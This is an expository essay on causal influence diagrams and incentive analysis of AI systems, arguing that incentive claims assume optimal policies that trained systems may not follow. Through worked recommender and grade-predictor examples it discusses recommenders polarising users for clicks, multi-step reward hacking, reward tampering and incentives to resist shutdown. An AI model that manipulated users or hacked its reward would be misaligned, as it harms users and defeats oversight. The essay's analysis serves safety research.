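# Causal incentive analysis of AI systems and its assumption of optimal policies

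## What a causal incentive analysis is

Causal incentive analysis is a method for predicting what a decision-making system will do from what it can observe, what it can affect and what earns it reward. An analyst draws these facts as a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects in which some variables stand for decisions and others for rewards. The analyst then works out which variables the system would benefit from knowing, which it should respond to and which it would benefit from controlling. The method doesn't require access to the system's code or internal workings. Researchers have used it to ask whether a content recommender has an incentive to manipulate its users' opinions, whether a program that predicts students' grades has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, and whether an AI system has an incentive to resist an instruction to shut down.

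The answers assume that the system behaves optimally. In the standard theory, an incentive is a fact about the best possible behaviour in the situation the analyst has modelled, but real systems get their behaviour from training, which often falls short of that optimum.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar alarm, which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off and which can lead to a call from the security company. A causal model adds to the graph the values each variable can take and the probability of each value given the variable's causes. Many models can share one graph, because the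 graph shows only which variables affect which others.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a lawn and a sprinkler to show how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The sprinkler is on half the time. The lawn is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Someone who sees a healthy lawn can conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9, but laying healthy turf leaves that probability at 0.5, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. The lawn is downstream of the sprinkler, so switching the sprinkler on makes the lawn healthy with probability 0.9.

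A variable's potential response is the value it would take under an intervention. If O is a person's opinion and D is the post they read, O<sub>d</sub> is the opinion they would hold if somebody made them read post d. Potential responses describe particular cases as well as averages, and probabilities alone do not determine them. Suppose, adapting Carey's example, that nine lawns in ten are healthy only if watered and the tenth is healthy only if left dry. Alternatively, suppose that eight in ten are healthy only if watered, one is always healthy and one always dies. In both cases, 90% of watered lawns and 10% of unwatered lawns are healthy. But the cases differ in how often a healthy watered lawn would also have been healthy without water, which is never in the first case and one time in nine in the second.

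Structural causal models handle this by putting all the randomness in background variables, which represent whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as the type of lawn. Every other variable is a fixed function of its causes and its own background variable. The values of the background variables therefore determine the answer to every "what if" question.

### A recommender with two posts

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. The decision-maker tries to make the total of the utilities large. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. These variables are called its observations.

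*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies such diagrams to a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by using polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable. A simplified version has three variables. The decision D is whether the post is polarising (D = 1) or neutral (D = 0). The variable O is whether the user's opinion afterwards is polarised (O = 1) or not (O = 0). The utility U is the expected click rate. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. No arrow runs into D, so this recommender has no information about the individual user.

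To get numbers out of the diagram one needs a structural causal influence model, which consists of the diagram plus the functions and probabilities that fix how each non-decision variable comes about. Here, half of all users are susceptible, and that is the only background variable that matters. A polarising post polarises a susceptible user and leaves anyone else as they were, so it polarises a user with probability 0.5. A neutral post never polarises anybody. The click rate is

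U = 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D.

A polarised user clicks more, and for a given opinion the polarising post draws fewer clicks than the neutral one.

| Post shown | User | Opinion afterwards | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (D = 0) | Any | Not polarised (O = 0) | 0.50 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | Susceptible | Polarised (O = 1) | 0.70 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | Not susceptible | Not polarised (O = 0) | 0.40 |

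Half of the users who see the polarising post click at 0.70 and half at 0.40, which averages 0.55. The neutral post earns 0.50.

The polarising post gets more clicks only because of its effect on opinion. Nested potential responses, which place one hypothetical inside another, can measure this effect. If users see the neutral post but have the opinions that the polarising post would have given them, the average click rate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, a gain of 0.15. If they see the polarising post but have the opinions that the neutral post would have given them, the rate is 0.40, a loss of 0.10. The two effects add up to the net gain of 0.05.

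The model contains no function for D because D is determined by the policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to a decision. Since this recommender observes nothing, its policy is a single number, the probability p of showing the polarising post. The expected utility of a policy is its average utility over the randomness in the model, which is 0.50 + 0.05p in this case. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility attainable in the model. Here the only optimal policy is p = 1, which polarises half of all users.

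A policy's regret is the expected utility of an optimal policy minus that policy's expected utility. For the recommender, regret is 0.05 × (1 − p). A policy that never shows the polarising post has regret 0.05, which is five clicks in every hundred posts, or about 9% of the optimal policy's clicks. A policy with p = 0.2 has regret 0.04, and one with p = 0.9 has regret 0.005. The policy that never shows the post polarises nobody and gets only slightly fewer clicks than the optimal policy, which polarises half the users.

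Some conclusions follow from the diagram alone. Without the arrow from O to U, for instance, no choice of numbers can make it worthwhile to polarise users for the sake of clicks. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues treats this reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. An analyst can reach firm conclusions without knowing any quantities, but cannot tell which of two incentives is stronger, and has to know which variables cause which. For AI systems, the causes are often easier to identify than this suggests, because many of the arrows follow from how engineers designed the system and its objective.

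### From advice to prediction

Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and come from decision analysis, the practice of helping people and organisations choose well under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, present the diagram as something that a computer can process and people with little technical training can read, a bridge "between qualitative description and quantitative specification". Analysts had previously drawn decision trees, with a separate branch for every combination of choices and chance events. According to Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), the single diagram replaced much awkward work with trees. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* then supplied an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from any well-formed diagram, without first building a tree. The algorithm also made it easy to work out how much a piece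 of information would be worth to the decision-maker before the choice.

In this setting the optimal policy is advice to a client. A client who ignores it does worse, but the analysis is still correct.

In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues put a machine learning system in the place of the client in the diagrams and asked which variables it would have an incentive to observe and which it would have an incentive to control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that these definitions were too broad. Under them, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, though it has no means of doing so. They proposed narrower concepts limited to what the system can respond to or influence. The 2021 paper combined the two approaches and described the new use of the diagrams as a decision to "invert the perspective",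 so that diagrams once meant for improving decisions would predict the behaviour of trained systems. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt had founded a working group on causal models of incentives in late 2020.

The new use required a stricter kind of diagram. Carey explains in the 2024 thesis that the arrows in an ordinary influence diagram have a causal meaning only downstream of the decision, which is enough for comparing the effects of one's own options. An analyst who asks how a grade prediction would change if an applicant's race were different is intervening upstream of the decision, so the arrows there must be causal too.

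Most of the theory covers diagrams with a single decision, but choosing an entire policy for a long task can count as one decision. Single-decision diagrams also cover prediction from examples and problems in which a system picks one action at a time and receives a reward for each, as the recommender does.

The diagrams are still in use. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model build a causal influence diagram of its task before acting, use the diagram to choose its actions, and revise it along the way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

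Once diagrams were used to predict a machine's behaviour, the optimal policy took on a new role as the prediction, so any difference between that policy and what the machine does is a prediction error.

### What the word "agent" refers to

A prediction also has to be about a specific thing, but the literature uses the word "agent" loosely. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues apply it to bacteria, football teams and governments as well as to AI systems. Even within AI, the word can mean three things, and an incentive claim that holds for one may fail for another.

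It may mean the training process. For the recommender, this is the whole procedure that shows posts, records clicks and adjusts p to get more clicks. A diagram with clicks as its utility describes the procedure's goal. Even then, the diagram may need to differ from the true causal structure of the environment. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), influence diagrams represent the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which is not always the true one.

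It may mean the trained policy, the fixed rule that training has produced. Suppose the engineers stop training when p has reached 0.2. The program then shows users one polarising post in five, and will keep doing so even if polarised users no longer click more. Further training would respond to that change, but the frozen program cannot. For that reason, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces.

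The AI system being analysed may also be a component of a larger system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one part, the actor, chooses actions using feedback from another part, the critic, whose objective is to predict the reward accurately. Neither part alone has the objective "get reward", but together they pursue it. Similarly, a commercial recommender might contain one module that predicts clicks and another that ranks posts by those predictions. An analyst who draws a diagram for the click predictor alone, with accuracy as its utility, can miss an incentive of the combined system.

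Statements about incentives apply most naturally to the training process, because that process pushes towards higher utility, but people outside the laboratory deal with the trained policy. The Causal Incentives Working Group's *UAI 2023 tutorial* (2023) makes the same distinction for fairness audits. An auditor of a fixed model can choose a measure of fairness and compute it for that model, but an auditor of a training procedure needs to define what it means for the procedure to encourage unfairness. The tutorial's definition is that every optimal predictor is unfair. A procedure that meets this definition can still, on a given run, produce a fair model that is less accurate than it could have been.

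### From the optimal policy to the trained one

Optimal policies are useful to analyse because they can be calculated from the causal model before anyone trains an agent. DeepMind (2022) recommends the diagrams for spotting risks at that stage, when there is no trained policy to examine and the outcome of training depends on details that may not have been chosen yet. Carey and colleagues (2020) claim only that the method predicts behaviour "(imperfectly)", assuming the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes incentives as some of the forces that shape behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment.

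Those other forces can easily decide what the recommender does. Suppose a simple learner tries each post on 200 users and from then on shows whichever drew more clicks. The true click rates are 0.55 for the polarising post and 0.50 for the neutral one, but chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 0.05. The neutral post therefore comes out ahead in roughly one run in six, and the trained policy then never polarises anyone, although the incentive is the same in every run. A learner that never tried the polarising post would not polarise users either, and nothing in its records would show that it had regret 0.05.

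The opposite error is also possible. If the 0.1 in the formula were 0.2, the polarising post would earn only 0.45, so the optimal policy would always show the neutral one. A learner could still, by chance, settle on the polarising post and polarise its users, which the optimal policy would not do.

So an analyst may have drawn the right diagram, found the right numbers and correctly concluded that the optimal policy polarises users, and still not know what the deployed recommender does, because training may not have produced the optimal policy.

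## Where the definitions assume an optimal policy

People usually state incentive claims without all the conditions in their definitions. For example, "The recommender has an incentive to polarise its users" leaves out that the claim is about the optimal policies in one model with particular numbers. Before applying the claim to a trained system, an analyst has to work out which incentive concept it uses, whether it describes a diagram or a particular model, and where an optimal policy comes into the definition.

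The definitions assume an optimal policy in one of two ways. Some compare the best expected utility attainable in two situations, such as with and without a piece of information. Others require every optimal policy to have a particular feature of behaviour. The narrower concepts that Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020 also moved from the first kind of definition to the second.

### Comparing the best attainable utilities

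Write E<sub>π</sub>[U] for the expected utility of a policy π, and V\* for that of an optimal policy:

V\* = max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U].

An observation is material if deleting the arrow from it to the decision lowers V\*. Value of information extends this idea to variables the system does not observe. Such a variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would make it material. The variable cannot lie downstream of the decision, because the new arrow would create a cycle.

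Suppose the recommender's diagram now includes a user's susceptibility as a variable S, with an arrow from S to the opinion O. The best policy for a recommender that could observe S would be to show the polarising post to susceptible users, who click at a rate of 0.70, and the neutral post to everyone else, who click at 0.50. The average click rate would be 0.60, compared with the 0.55 the recommender can reach without observing S. S therefore has value of information, equal to the difference of 0.05.

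A variable X has value of control if the system could do better by choosing the rule that produces X as well as its own policy. With g standing for the new rule,

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U] < max<sub>π, g</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U<sub>g</sub>].

If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would do best by polarising everyone and showing them the neutral post, for a click rate of 0.80. If it could make every user susceptible, it could reach 0.70. Both O and S therefore have value of control, although the recommender can influence only O. Similarly, in an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, a man deciding whether to water his lawn would value control of the weather.

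Each of these figures is the difference between two maximum achievable values. A trained recommender that receives S as an extra input gains the 0.05 only if it learns to use the input well, and it gains nothing if it keeps its old policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues themselves note that value of information makes sense as a measure only if the decision-maker adapts appropriately to having the information.

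### Observations that an optimal policy can ignore

The diagram alone can sometimes show that an observation is worthless. The test is d-separation, which determines whether one variable can carry information about another, given the variables already known. It traces every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something on the path blocks it.

- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, the path is open unless B is known, in which case B blocks it.
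- In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless B, or something downstream of B, is known.

Colliders are the surprising case. In the burglar alarm example, burglaries and earthquakes are ordinarily independent, but once the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given the known variables in any model with that diagram.

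An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. Otherwise, an optimal policy need not depend on it. Deleting the arrow to the decision from each nonrequisite observation gives the minimal reduction of the diagram.

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies this to a hypothetical university whose program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and the high school they attended. Race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is how accurately it matches the true grade.

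Checking whether gender is requisite means treating the school and the predicted grade as known. One path runs from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy. This path is a chain, so knowing the predicted grade blocks it. Another path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the school, and then through education and the true grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it does not block the path, but the school is a fork, so knowing it does. Gender is therefore not requisite. The school is requisite, because nothing is known along the path from the school through education and the true grade to accuracy. The minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade and keeps everything else.

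### What every optimal policy does

A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one case. Formally, D<sub>x</sub>(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some setting ε of the background variables. There is a response incentive on X if all optimal policies respond to X. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, meaning a path that follows the arrows.

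In the grade predictor's minimal reduction, such a path runs from race through the school to the prediction, but none runs from gender. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it, even if others don't. Suppose that half the applicants belong to each of two racial groups, and that 80% of one group and 20% of the other went to a good school. Of students from good schools, 90% pass, compared with 30% of those from poor schools. The program predicts pass or fail, and its utility is the share of predictions that are right. The only optimal policy predicts a pass for applicants from good schools and a fail for the rest, and is right 80% of the time. Changing every applicant's race would move at least 60% of them between good and poor schools and change their predictions, so this model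 has a response incentive on race.

If 60% of students from poor schools pass instead, the best prediction is a pass for everybody, which is right 75% of the time. The only optimal policy ignores the school and so ignores race. The diagram is the same, but this model has no response incentive.

According to Carey's 2024 thesis, it is an open question how often a model has an incentive that its diagram admits. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that almost all models probably have the incentive, by analogy with a known result about d-separation. The example is evidence against such a strong claim. Every number in its second version can change slightly and the best prediction will still be a pass for everybody, so models without the incentive are not rare coincidences.

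A response incentive requires all optimal policies to respond, so its absence guarantees only that at least one optimal policy does not respond. Suppose that exactly half the students from poor schools pass. Any prediction for them is then right half the time, so a program that predicts a pass for the women among them and a fail for the men is optimal. Its decisions depend on gender, but there is no response incentive on gender because another optimal policy ignores it. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a person's sensitive attribute would not change the decision about them. Carey and colleagues state that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair if and only if there is no response incentive on the attribute.

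A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, or the reverse, so it matters which concept a claim uses. In the first version of the grade model, race has a response incentive but no value of information, because adding it to the inputs would leave accuracy at 80%. Everitt and colleagues consider removing the school from the inputs. The best accuracy drops to 60%, and race no longer has a response incentive. But race now has value of information, because adding it to the inputs would raise the best accuracy to 68%.

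The instrumental control incentive concerns what the system influences. In the 2020 wording, there is one on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, some set of observations pa<sub>D</sub> that can occur and some alternative decision d satisfy

E<sub>π\*</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa<sub>D</sub>] ≠ E<sub>π\*</sub>[U | pa<sub>D</sub>].

The left side is the expected utility when the system decides as usual but X takes the value that d would have given it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

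The recommender's optimal policy gets a rate of 0.55, which drops to 0.40 if users see the same post but hold the opinions that the neutral post would have given them. Because the two rates differ, the model has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The formula uses "≠" where a reader might expect "<", which makes the concept broader than its name suggests. Suppose the polarising post lowers the click rate by 0.2 instead of 0.1, so that the neutral post is optimal at 0.50. Swapping in the opinions that the polarising post would have produced raises the rate to 0.65, so the incentive still exists even though the optimal policy polarises nobody. The recommender would get more clicks from polarised users, but the only post that polarises them loses more clicks than the polarisation adds.

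An optimal policy can also change users' opinions when there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. If we remove the arrow from O to U and make the polarising post more clickable in itself, with U = 0.50 + 0.05·D, the optimal policy shows that post and polarises half the users. Their opinions no longer affect clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Carey introduced the impact incentive for side effects like this one. Its definition requires a baseline policy, a measure of distance between outcomes and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X and the value X would have had under the baseline is greater than c. Carey's motivating case is a recommender whose persuasive videos are ones that users would have preferred to click on anyway.

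| Click rate | Optimal post | Click rate under it | Same post, opinions from the other post | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Users polarised by the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D | Polarising | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes | Half |
| 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.2·D | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.65 | Yes | None |
| 0.5 + 0.05·D | Polarising | 0.55 | 0.55 | No | Half |

If the baseline shows only neutral posts, and the distance is 1 for a user whose opinion differs and 0 otherwise, the last column gives the expected distance, which is 0.5 for the top and bottom models and 0 for the middle one. The top and bottom models then have an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.5. If the baseline always shows the polarising post, only the middle model has one. Anyone who reports an impact incentive therefore has to report the baseline too.

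Here are the six concepts together, with D for the decision:

| Concept | Condition in a particular model | Where optimality enters | The diagram admits it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality of an observation X | V\* falls without the arrow from X to D | Maximum over policies | X is requisite |
| Value of information of X | X would be material with an arrow to D | Maximum over policies | X would be requisite with an arrow to D |
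| Value of control of X | V\* rises if the system also chooses the rule for X | Maximum over policies | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Response incentive on X | Some intervention on X changes the decision | All optimal policies | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | Utility changes if X takes the value another decision would give it | All optimal policies | A directed path runs from D through X to a utility |
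| Impact incentive on X | X differs from its baseline value by more than c on average | All optimal policies | X and a utility are both downstream of D |

In tasks with several decisions, an analyst who reports an incentive at one step may also be assuming that the system chose optimally at earlier steps. Carey gives the example of a two-digit combination lock that opens on 9-9, with a utility of 1 for opening it. If the system has entered 9 first, there is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but if it has entered 8, the second digit makes no difference and there is no such incentive.

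### Whether the assumption is hidden

Each definition makes the assumption visible by including the word "optimal" or a maximum. The researchers have also stated it directly. In 2020 Carey and colleagues supposed that the agent is "smart enough" and concluded that the analysis relies on the agent "being sufficiently capable of attaining utility". Everitt and colleagues had put it more bluntly in 2019, writing under the heading of limitations that a "perfect rationality assumption is implicit throughout our work" and that it is "almost always unrealistic". They defended it on the grounds that perfect rationality is the limit that increasing intelligence approaches, so it gives a clue to what an agent strives towards.

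The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which has become the standard reference, lists three limitations in its closing discussion: the causal structure must be known, the strength of incentives can't be compared, and causal diagrams can't easily express causal relationships that change over time. It doesn't list the assumption that policies are optimal.

The three limitations listed at the end of the paper don't include the gap between a trained policy and an optimal one. That omission would be reasonable if the paper offered only theorems, because the theorems are about optimal policies and are true of them. But the paper also tries to predict what trained systems do, and for that purpose the gap is at least as serious as any of the listed limitations.

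Wording elsewhere makes this gap easy to miss. Where Carey's thesis extends the definitions to several decisions, it proposes looking at the optimal policies to learn the incentives "when a model is fully trained". But a model can finish training without being optimal, as the recommender does in the one run in six where it settles on the neutral post. And after showing that the recommender's diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion, the 2021 paper states that opinion "has" one, which no diagram can establish.

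The assumption of an optimal policy is visible in the formulas but much harder to find in the prose that people cite.

### How "an optimal policy would" becomes "the system will"

Other researchers who apply the theory tend to drop its qualifications. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way of building incentives into personal AI assistants, summarises the 2021 analysis as follows: given a causal graph, "it tells us what the agent is incentivized to do". But a graph alone shows only which incentives are possible, and showing which are present requires numbers. The summary also replaces "every optimal policy" with "the agent".

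A more careful application shows the same drift within a few pages. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of training AI systems that is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy spread over several actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action based on all the rewards that follow. MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Using a causal influence diagram, the paper states as a theorem that a MONA agent "has" a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them.

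Under the theorem, the diagram alone can show that an agent has no incentive on a later state, since a missing path rules one out in every model. It cannot show that the agent does have an incentive, because a path shows only that the diagram admits one. The intuitive gloss on the theorem, that an agent has an incentive to control something if it could achieve a higher utility by controlling it directly, describes value of control, which includes things the agent cannot influence.

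Farquhar and colleagues then turn to behaviour, writing that even if the agent "knows" how to hack the reward undetectably, it will not "choose" to, because it does not "care" about later returns. The quotation marks are theirs and signal some caution, but this is still a claim about what the agent will do. They are more exact in their introduction, where they write that the method does not guarantee that the policy will avoid multi-step reward hacks and only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for them. A system might still pursue such hacks because of a "character" that its developers had instilled by other means. Stated in full, the negative half of the theorem is that later states make no difference to the objective that each action is trained on. The evidence that trained systems behave accordingly has to come from their experiments, in which ordinary reinforcement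 learning produced multi-step hacks and MONA did not.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explicitly moves from a causal diagram to a prediction about behaviour. It identifies a causal path that introduces an instrumental control incentive on users' later preferences, then argues that if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing those preferences, "an advanced RL [reinforcement learning] agent would likely learn to exploit" the opportunity. The words "advanced" and "likely" stand in for the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal, and the diagram doesn't support either word.

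The same paper offers a way to avoid the slip by separately defining when a particular recommender exploits user tampering. The definition compares the policy the recommender learned with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The recommender exploits tampering if the two policies choose differently in some state.

With opinions in place of preferences, the learner that tries each post on 200 users would almost always keep the neutral post if posts could not change opinions, because the polarising post would earn 0.40 and the neutral post 0.50. Since posts do change opinions, it keeps the polarising post in about five runs out of six, and in those runs it exploits its influence on opinion. In the other runs it shows the neutral post, as it would have done without that influence, and exploits nothing. The instrumental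 control incentive is the same in every run.

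## Which conclusions still hold for a suboptimal policy

A conclusion about incentives carries over to a trained policy only if its proof covers that policy. Some proofs cover every policy the system could follow. Others show only that one optimal policy, or every optimal policy, behaves in a certain way. Most of the proofs are in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues and in Carey's thesis, where readers can check which policies each one covers.

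### When a path is missing

The conclusion that carries over most readily to suboptimal policies is that a diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on a variable X. It follows whenever no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility. If no path runs from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the system decides, so replacing that value with the one another decision would have produced changes nothing. If paths run from D to X but none runs from X to a utility, the replacement may change X but not utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula in the definition are equal for every setting of the background variables.

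The proof starts from an arbitrary policy and doesn't assume it is optimal, so its conclusion holds for a half-trained recommender, or one that picks posts at random, as well as for the best possible one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for designs in which a system has no incentive to interfere with the process that computes its reward, and argued that such designs are robust to "arbitrary increases in agent capability". The same reasoning applies to decreases in capability.

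In the version of the recommender where opinion doesn't affect clicks, no policy gains or loses clicks by changing users' opinions, but the side effects described earlier remain, and a policy with p = 0.2 still polarises a tenth of its users. Carey remarks that removing the incentive to influence a delicate variable works only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and considers it an open question when this holds.

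The conclusion also applies only to the utility in the diagram. Suppose that training on clicks produced a program that favours posts likely to draw comments, and that polarised users comment more. Clicks still don't depend on opinion, and the theorem is still true, but the program picks polarising posts because of their effect on opinion. Training can produce goals that differ from the reward, and no theorem about the reward rules out the incentives those goals create.

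A verdict of "no incentive" that comes from the numbers instead of the diagram is much weaker. Suppose polarised users click more, but only on polarising posts:

U = 0.5 + D·(0.3·O − 0.2).

The polarising post now earns 0.60 from susceptible users and 0.30 from the rest, an average of 0.45, so the optimal policy always shows the neutral post for 0.50. Under that policy clicks don't depend on opinion, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, although its diagram admits one. But a recommender that shows the polarising post with probability p = 0.1 earns 0.495, and would earn 0.48 if it showed the same posts but users had the opinions that the neutral post produces. The two sides of the formula differ whenever p is above zero, so the conclusion that there is no incentive doesn't apply to a trained policy that shows the polarising post even occasionally.

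The absence of an impact incentive on a variable X can be proved in two ways, and only one of them shows that no policy affects X. According to Carey's theorem, a diagram admits an impact incentive on X only if both X and some utility are downstream of the decision. If X is not downstream, no policy can affect it. If X is downstream but no utility is, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which has no impact relative to itself. A recommender that earns a flat fee regardless of clicks therefore has no impact incentive, but it may still polarise its users.

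### When one optimal policy ignores the variable

A diagram admits no response incentive on X if no directed path runs from X to the decision in the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without its nonrequisite observations. The proof takes any optimal policy and fixes each nonrequisite observation at one value. In the grade predictor, for example, the program might treat every applicant as a woman. Gender carries no information about the true grade once the school is known, so the altered program is as accurate as the original. The proof therefore shows only that at least one optimal program ignores gender.

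A program that falls even slightly short of the optimum may respond to gender. In the first version of the grade model, 90% of students from good schools pass and 30% of those from poor schools do. Suppose that half the applicants from each kind of school are women. If a program wrongly predicts a pass for one in a hundred women from poor schools and never makes that mistake with men, its predictions depend on gender, but its regret is only 0.001.

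Low regret limits how often this happens. Choosing the worse prediction lowers expected accuracy by 0.4 for an applicant from a poor school (from 0.7 to 0.3) and by 0.8 for one from a good school. A program with regret 0.01 can therefore depart from the best prediction for at most 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5% of applicants. In general, the share of cases in which a policy departs from the optimal decision is at most its regret divided by the smallest loss a departure can cause.

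When two decisions are equally good, that loss is zero and the limit disappears, as in the earlier case where exactly half the students from poor schools pass. A near-tie weakens the limit almost as much. If 49% of students from poor schools pass, the best prediction for them is a fail. A program that predicts a pass for all the women among them loses 0.02 on a quarter of the applicants, or 0.005 overall. Few auditors would notice a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy, yet every woman from a poor school gets a different prediction from a man with the same record. Exact ties are also common when the utility leaves something out. If two neutral posts get the same number of clicks, the recommender's choice between them can depend on a user's race without affecting its score.

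The verdict of no response incentive on X covers every policy only when no directed path runs from X to the decision in the full diagram, before any reduction. Removing the school from the grade predictor's inputs eliminates every such path from race, so even a badly trained program cannot respond to race. Everitt and colleagues correctly conclude that the redesigned system has no response incentive on gender either, but gender is still an input, so a trained program may use it. To guarantee that a trained program does not respond to gender, an analyst has to remove it too and check that no remaining input is an effect of it. A first name in the application file, for example, would restore a path from gender to the decision.

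### What this means for counterfactual fairness

The theorem that links counterfactual fairness to response incentives is about optimal programs, so it doesn't establish whether a trained program is fair. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal program is fair, but training may produce an unfair one. With a response incentive, every optimal program is unfair, but a trained program may still be fair if it is inaccurate enough. In the first model of grades, for example, a program that predicts a pass for everybody ignores race and is right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for an optimal program.

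A program that makes random choices can be counterfactually fair even if changing an applicant's gender would change the decision. This is because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities, while a response incentive concerns whether an individual decision would change. Suppose a program flips a coin for each applicant from a poor school and predicts a pass for women on heads and for men on tails. Each of these applicants has a 50% chance of a pass whatever their gender, so the program is counterfactually fair. Yet changing any one applicant's gender, with the coin landing the same way, would reverse the prediction. The proof avoids this problem by replacing a random optimal policy with a deterministic one that is equally good. An auditor has to test a trained program as it is, and so must choose which property to check. Rerunning each application with the gender changed and the same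 random seed tests for response, whereas comparing pass rates over many seeds tests for fairness.

### Trained models that respond to irrelevant text

Language models often respond to things that an optimal policy could ignore. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compared the accuracy of 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an added irrelevant passage. Given the question, the passage carries no information about the right answer, so there is no response incentive on it, but it still lowered accuracy. The drop was about the same for models that reason step by step by default and models with no reasoning mode, though the estimates don't rule out modest differences.

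*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) asked models questions about images and added text unrelated to the image. Accuracy generally fell, and in most settings the models answered "yes" less often. The effect was usually larger when the prompt presented the same text as possibly related to the image. The experiment also recorded the flip rate, the share of individual answers that change when the text appears. The flip rate measures response, as the theory defines it, almost directly. It is a better measure than accuracy because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in an average.

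The text was irrelevant to the test but arguably not to the training. In ordinary writing, a passage that comes with a question usually bears on it, so a model that has learned to use such passages has learned something useful. A diagram with the exam score as its utility leaves that out, which shows how easily an analyst can choose the wrong utility. Whitespace is a cleaner case because it is hard to see as informative under any objective. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded problems with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, and performance dropped by 48% for a Llama model on one task and by 30% for a Mistral model on a set of school mathematics problems.

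### How close to optimal is close enough

Positive verdicts, such as "this observation is material" or "every optimal policy responds to this variable", apply to a trained policy only if its regret is small enough. The threshold is easy to derive for an observation X. Write V\*<sub>−X</sub> for the best expected utility attainable without seeing X. A policy that ignores X would work just as well in the model without the arrow from X to the decision, so it earns at most V\*<sub>−X</sub>. Its regret is then at least

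V\* − V\*<sub>−X</sub>,

which is the value of the observation. A policy with less regret than that must be using X. Since V\* appears in both the regret and the threshold, it cancels out, and the analyst doesn't need to know the optimum at all. Any policy that earns more than V\*<sub>−X</sub> uses X.

The recommender can earn at most 0.60 if it sees whether a user is susceptible, and at most 0.55 if it doesn't. A trained recommender that earns 0.57 must therefore be using that information, but one that earns 0.54 may be ignoring it. Every optimal policy uses the information, but that isn't evidence of whether a policy earning 0.54 does.

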